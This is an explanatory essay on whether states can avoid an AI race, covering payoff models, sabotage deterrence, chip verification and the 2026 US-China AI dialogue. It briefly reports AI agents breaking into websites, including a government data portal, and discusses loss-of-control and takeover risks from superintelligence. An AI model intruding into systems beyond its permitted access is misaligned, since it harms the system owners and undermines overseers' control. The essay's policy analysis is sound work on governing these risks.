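Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, because the uncertainty turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also paid each player 5 cents. A player who contributed a chip therefore spent €1 to gain 20 cents, while the ten players together gained €2.

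Reducing the uncertainty a little would not have helped. With these payoffs, contributing an expensive chip is in a player's own interest only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in how people behaved. Groups usually failed when the range was wider than this, but often succeeded when it was narrower.

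Nobody has identified the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous, and governments haven't agreed on even a wide range for it. If the experiments are a guide, agreeing that a loss of control would be terrible won't produce restraint as long as each state can believe that one more model is probably safe. States could agree on an artificial limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for a training run. Inspectors could check compliance, but crossing the limit would not by itself cause a disaster, so penalties would have to deter states as fear of the threshold deterred participants in the experiments.

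The comparison is rough. The players risked a few euros, and a player who held back a chip saved money but gained no power over the others. States might gain such power by racing, which would make cooperation on AI harder. But two governments might be enough for an AI agreement, whereas the experiment needed ten people to cooperate.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the argument against a moratorium that each state would do better to keep going even if both would prefer to stop. It models two states competing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), each of which either races or pauses. In the model, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused.

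A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state, so if *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing also slows a state as much as losing 0.15 of capability would.

Suppose two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and luck plays only a small part in who wins (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%, but it also runs the 15% risk, so racing is worth 0.695 − 0.123*C*. This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so a state would then rather pause if its rival does.

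A state will pause even while its rival races only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between the two values is an assurance game. The formulas give a different pattern when one state is ahead by 0.2:

| What the states do | Value of *C*, equal states | Value of *C*, one state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
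| The leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the third row, the leader can pause and still win 62% of the time. The state behind it races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Trust wouldn't help the leader, since the other state would race even if it were sure the leader would hold back. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion.

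A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. With *W* at 0.7, two equal states need a *C* of only 0.8 before a joint pause is stable. The threshold also falls when luck plays a larger part in the outcome, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances.

The model is more favourable to a moratorium than it first appears, because it assumes that someone always gets safe superintelligence, even when both states pause. A pause in the model means slower, careful development, whereas many advocates want a halt that would leave both states without the technology for years. If each state valued that outcome at a quarter of a safe win, the threshold for two equal states would rise from 1.6 to 3.6.

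The 15% figure is also a judgement. It lies between a median forecast of about 5% for human extinction and surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Both states in the model agree on the figure, but real governments may not.

Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and the network of safety institutes that followed the 2024 Seoul summit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and neither summit obliged any state to limit development. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, although this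 doesn't affect the paper's algebra.

### Does the winner take everything?

In *Against racing to AGI*, which includes a payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it will give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who gets that power, and some rival is racing or will race. They first accept all four and argue that racing would still be too dangerous.

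They list five catastrophes that racing makes more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* describes three of them: preventive war, loss of control and seizure of power. The fourth is that a series of disruptions could break down institutions one after another. The fifth is that people could gradually hand over so many decisions to obedient AI systems that they no longer governed themselves. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. If racing added an independent 3% risk of each, the risk of at least one would be about 14%.

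Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. They also argue that AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. That possibility supports the belief that winning would be decisive, but it also makes the race more frightening to the state that is behind, which increases the risk of war.

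A state with superintelligence might not win a decisive victory over its rivals, even if AI progress is very fast. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe. A state with superintelligence would still have to turn its advantage into factories and weapons while its rivals kept their existing nuclear forces and tried to steal the technology. But a sufficiently capable AI might find ways around those obstacles that nobody has thought of. Fear that superintelligence would be decisive is enough to make governments race, even if they are unsure that it would be.

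The risks are also shared less evenly than Roussel's model assumes. A loss of control over superintelligence would threaten both countries, but misuse by a victorious government would mostly threaten the losers. Each side therefore has a reason to fear the other's success more than its own, and a treaty that dealt only with loss of control would not reduce that fear.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a state might be justified in racing if its rival were certain to race, but they think its rival is unlikely to be certain to race, because a state can influence what its rival does. In the assurance game, announcing a race to get ahead of the other side may itself persuade that side to race.

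### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain states that don't trust each other enough for a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this situation.

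Deterrence works here by making it less rewarding to race alone. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a party gets 4 by racing while the other holds back, and 3 if both hold back. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, holding back is the better choice when sabotage has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. Neither side has to promise anything or believe that the other means well.

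Nuclear deterrence relies on a state's ability to recognise that someone has attacked it. A state that threatens sabotage has to act earlier, on evidence about what a project might become. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are bids for dominance, and spies identify 90% of those bids but also raise false alarms over 10% of ordinary projects. Only about a third of the alarms would then be genuine, and a state that acted on every one would mostly attack ordinary research.

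Sabotage may also come too late. Once a model has been trained, its owner can copy the weights elsewhere, so destroying the data centre would achieve little. States that expected attacks would probably scatter their computers or put them underground, which would make both the threat and any later treaty harder to carry out. A state whose data centres were attacked might also attack in return. Agreed limits on what counts as a bid for dominance would reduce these dangers, but states that could agree on such limits would already have made some progress towards a treaty.

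### What players do in simulated races

Some researchers use games to study AI races, because nobody can rerun a real one with different diplomacy. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, choose what research and policies to pursue, and respond to one another and to crises over several imagined years. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games, played over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

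Players often raced, which tended to destabilise the game. Good endings almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a player could lose an expensive lead to theft. An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a whole game.

These results can help identify ways an agreement might fail, but they can't show how often real agreements would fail. The games' designers decided how dangerous fast development was and what safety work could achieve, so the frequency of disasters partly reflects their beliefs. The findings come from facilitators' experience of running games for different audiences, and the researchers did not randomly assign players to different rules. Players also had only a few hours, didn't answer to voters and had nothing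 at stake. A real finance minister might be more cautious than a player in that role, or more willing to cheat because the gains would be real.

### What inspectors could check

The two-firm model suggests that an agreement between rivals can survive suspicion only if cheating is detected quickly. Physical evidence is the easiest to detect. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, enough to power a small city. Satellites can photograph the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. Because few factories make the chips, inspectors could record each chip's serial number when it is sold and later check that the chip is where its owner says it is.

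| What a treaty might limit | How a rival could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Sales records, serial numbers and visits | Smuggling, or a secret factory |
| Size of data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Many small sites, or one underground |
| Computing power used in a training run | Records from the chips, which inspectors partly repeat | Undeclared chips, or training disguised as ordinary use |
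| Dangerous abilities | Tests on the model | A model that the state never declares |
| Research on better methods | Interviews, informants and spying | Keeping the work among a few people |

A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the declared training and see whether the results matched. The inspected state would worry about giving away its model, so the two sides might have to build a secure facility that both trusted.

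Research ideas are much harder to inspect than data centers. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that first required 90,000 chips would need only 10,000 two years later. A fixed limit on chips would then allow increasingly dangerous models, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. A team can also improve an existing model with relatively little computing power, or steal someone else's. Verification is therefore most convincing for very large new training runs and least convincing for what people do with existing models.

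Rented computing also makes inspection harder, because an inspector who finds every chip in its proper place may still not know which countries' developers are using the chips from abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, says that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November. China objected. The US aimed to restrict a competitor, but a treaty would need similar information about who rents which chips and servers.

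Amodei's plan calls for agreement first among developers in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, and these agreements need different amounts of verification. Democratic governments can already use domestic courts and outside evaluators to check their own companies. An agreement with authoritarian governments would require each side to let a military rival see some of its most valuable facilities. If only the democracies reached an agreement, they would have to decide how much of their lead to give up for safety.

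### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

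The United States and China used different names for the dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers that term, often shortened to SI, for the technology in general, whereas researchers use superintelligence only for systems that surpass people. A treaty on "super intelligence" could therefore cover every chatbot, or no existing system, depending on whose definition it used.

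The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Beijing would have to work out whether Washington had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the same article, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks what qualifies as an incident under the text and who will answer at each end. A stolen model, a computer break-in and a market crash would each concern different officials.

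A channel also can't prove that the caller is telling the truth. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. An honest government would probably have to share technical evidence to be believed, and some of that evidence would reveal how its systems work.

Describing American aims on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

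Exchanging methods for testing AI systems is a modest step that suits two states that have little trust in each other. Each benefits from a better test whatever the other does with it, so neither has much reason to cheat. However, each state would probably keep a test to itself if it revealed how to build the dangerous ability it measures.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting that left large disagreements over AI chips unresolved. Xi said that the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese account, which also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its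 own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems. The report also says that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is broader, since it covers all major military operations.

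The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is also much less definite. A commander might approve a whole operation once or confirm every strike, and both could count as human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because a weapon with a human in control can look the same from outside as one without. Still, both sides have reason not to let software start a war by mistake, so they may partly keep to the understanding even without monitoring.

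The separate dialogue was planned for November, but it is unconfirmed whether it met. On 8 October a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry would not give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, then reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. It counts the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first round. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next round as due that month. No report that it took place seems to have appeared by early December. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but at a leaders' meeting, not in the exchange on testing that Bessent had described.

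### Where each government stands on slowing down

The American government opposes a slowdown. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle AI, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Trump's public statements suggest a low estimate of the harm from losing control and a high value on winning, the combination that leads to a race in Roussel's model.

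China's position is less clear. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language article *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). Xi's remarks in Shenzhen went further on human control. In neither statement did China offer to slow development or name a condition under which it would. China could call for human control and still develop AI at any speed, as long as the government believes that its systems remain under control.

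Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told reporters that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That confidence could also make a deal harder, because Trump has less to gain from a joint pause if he expects to win, and Xi may suspect that any limit is meant to preserve the American lead. China might accept a slowdown more readily if it came with access to chips, but the rules of 16 November moved in the opposite direction three days before the presidents met.
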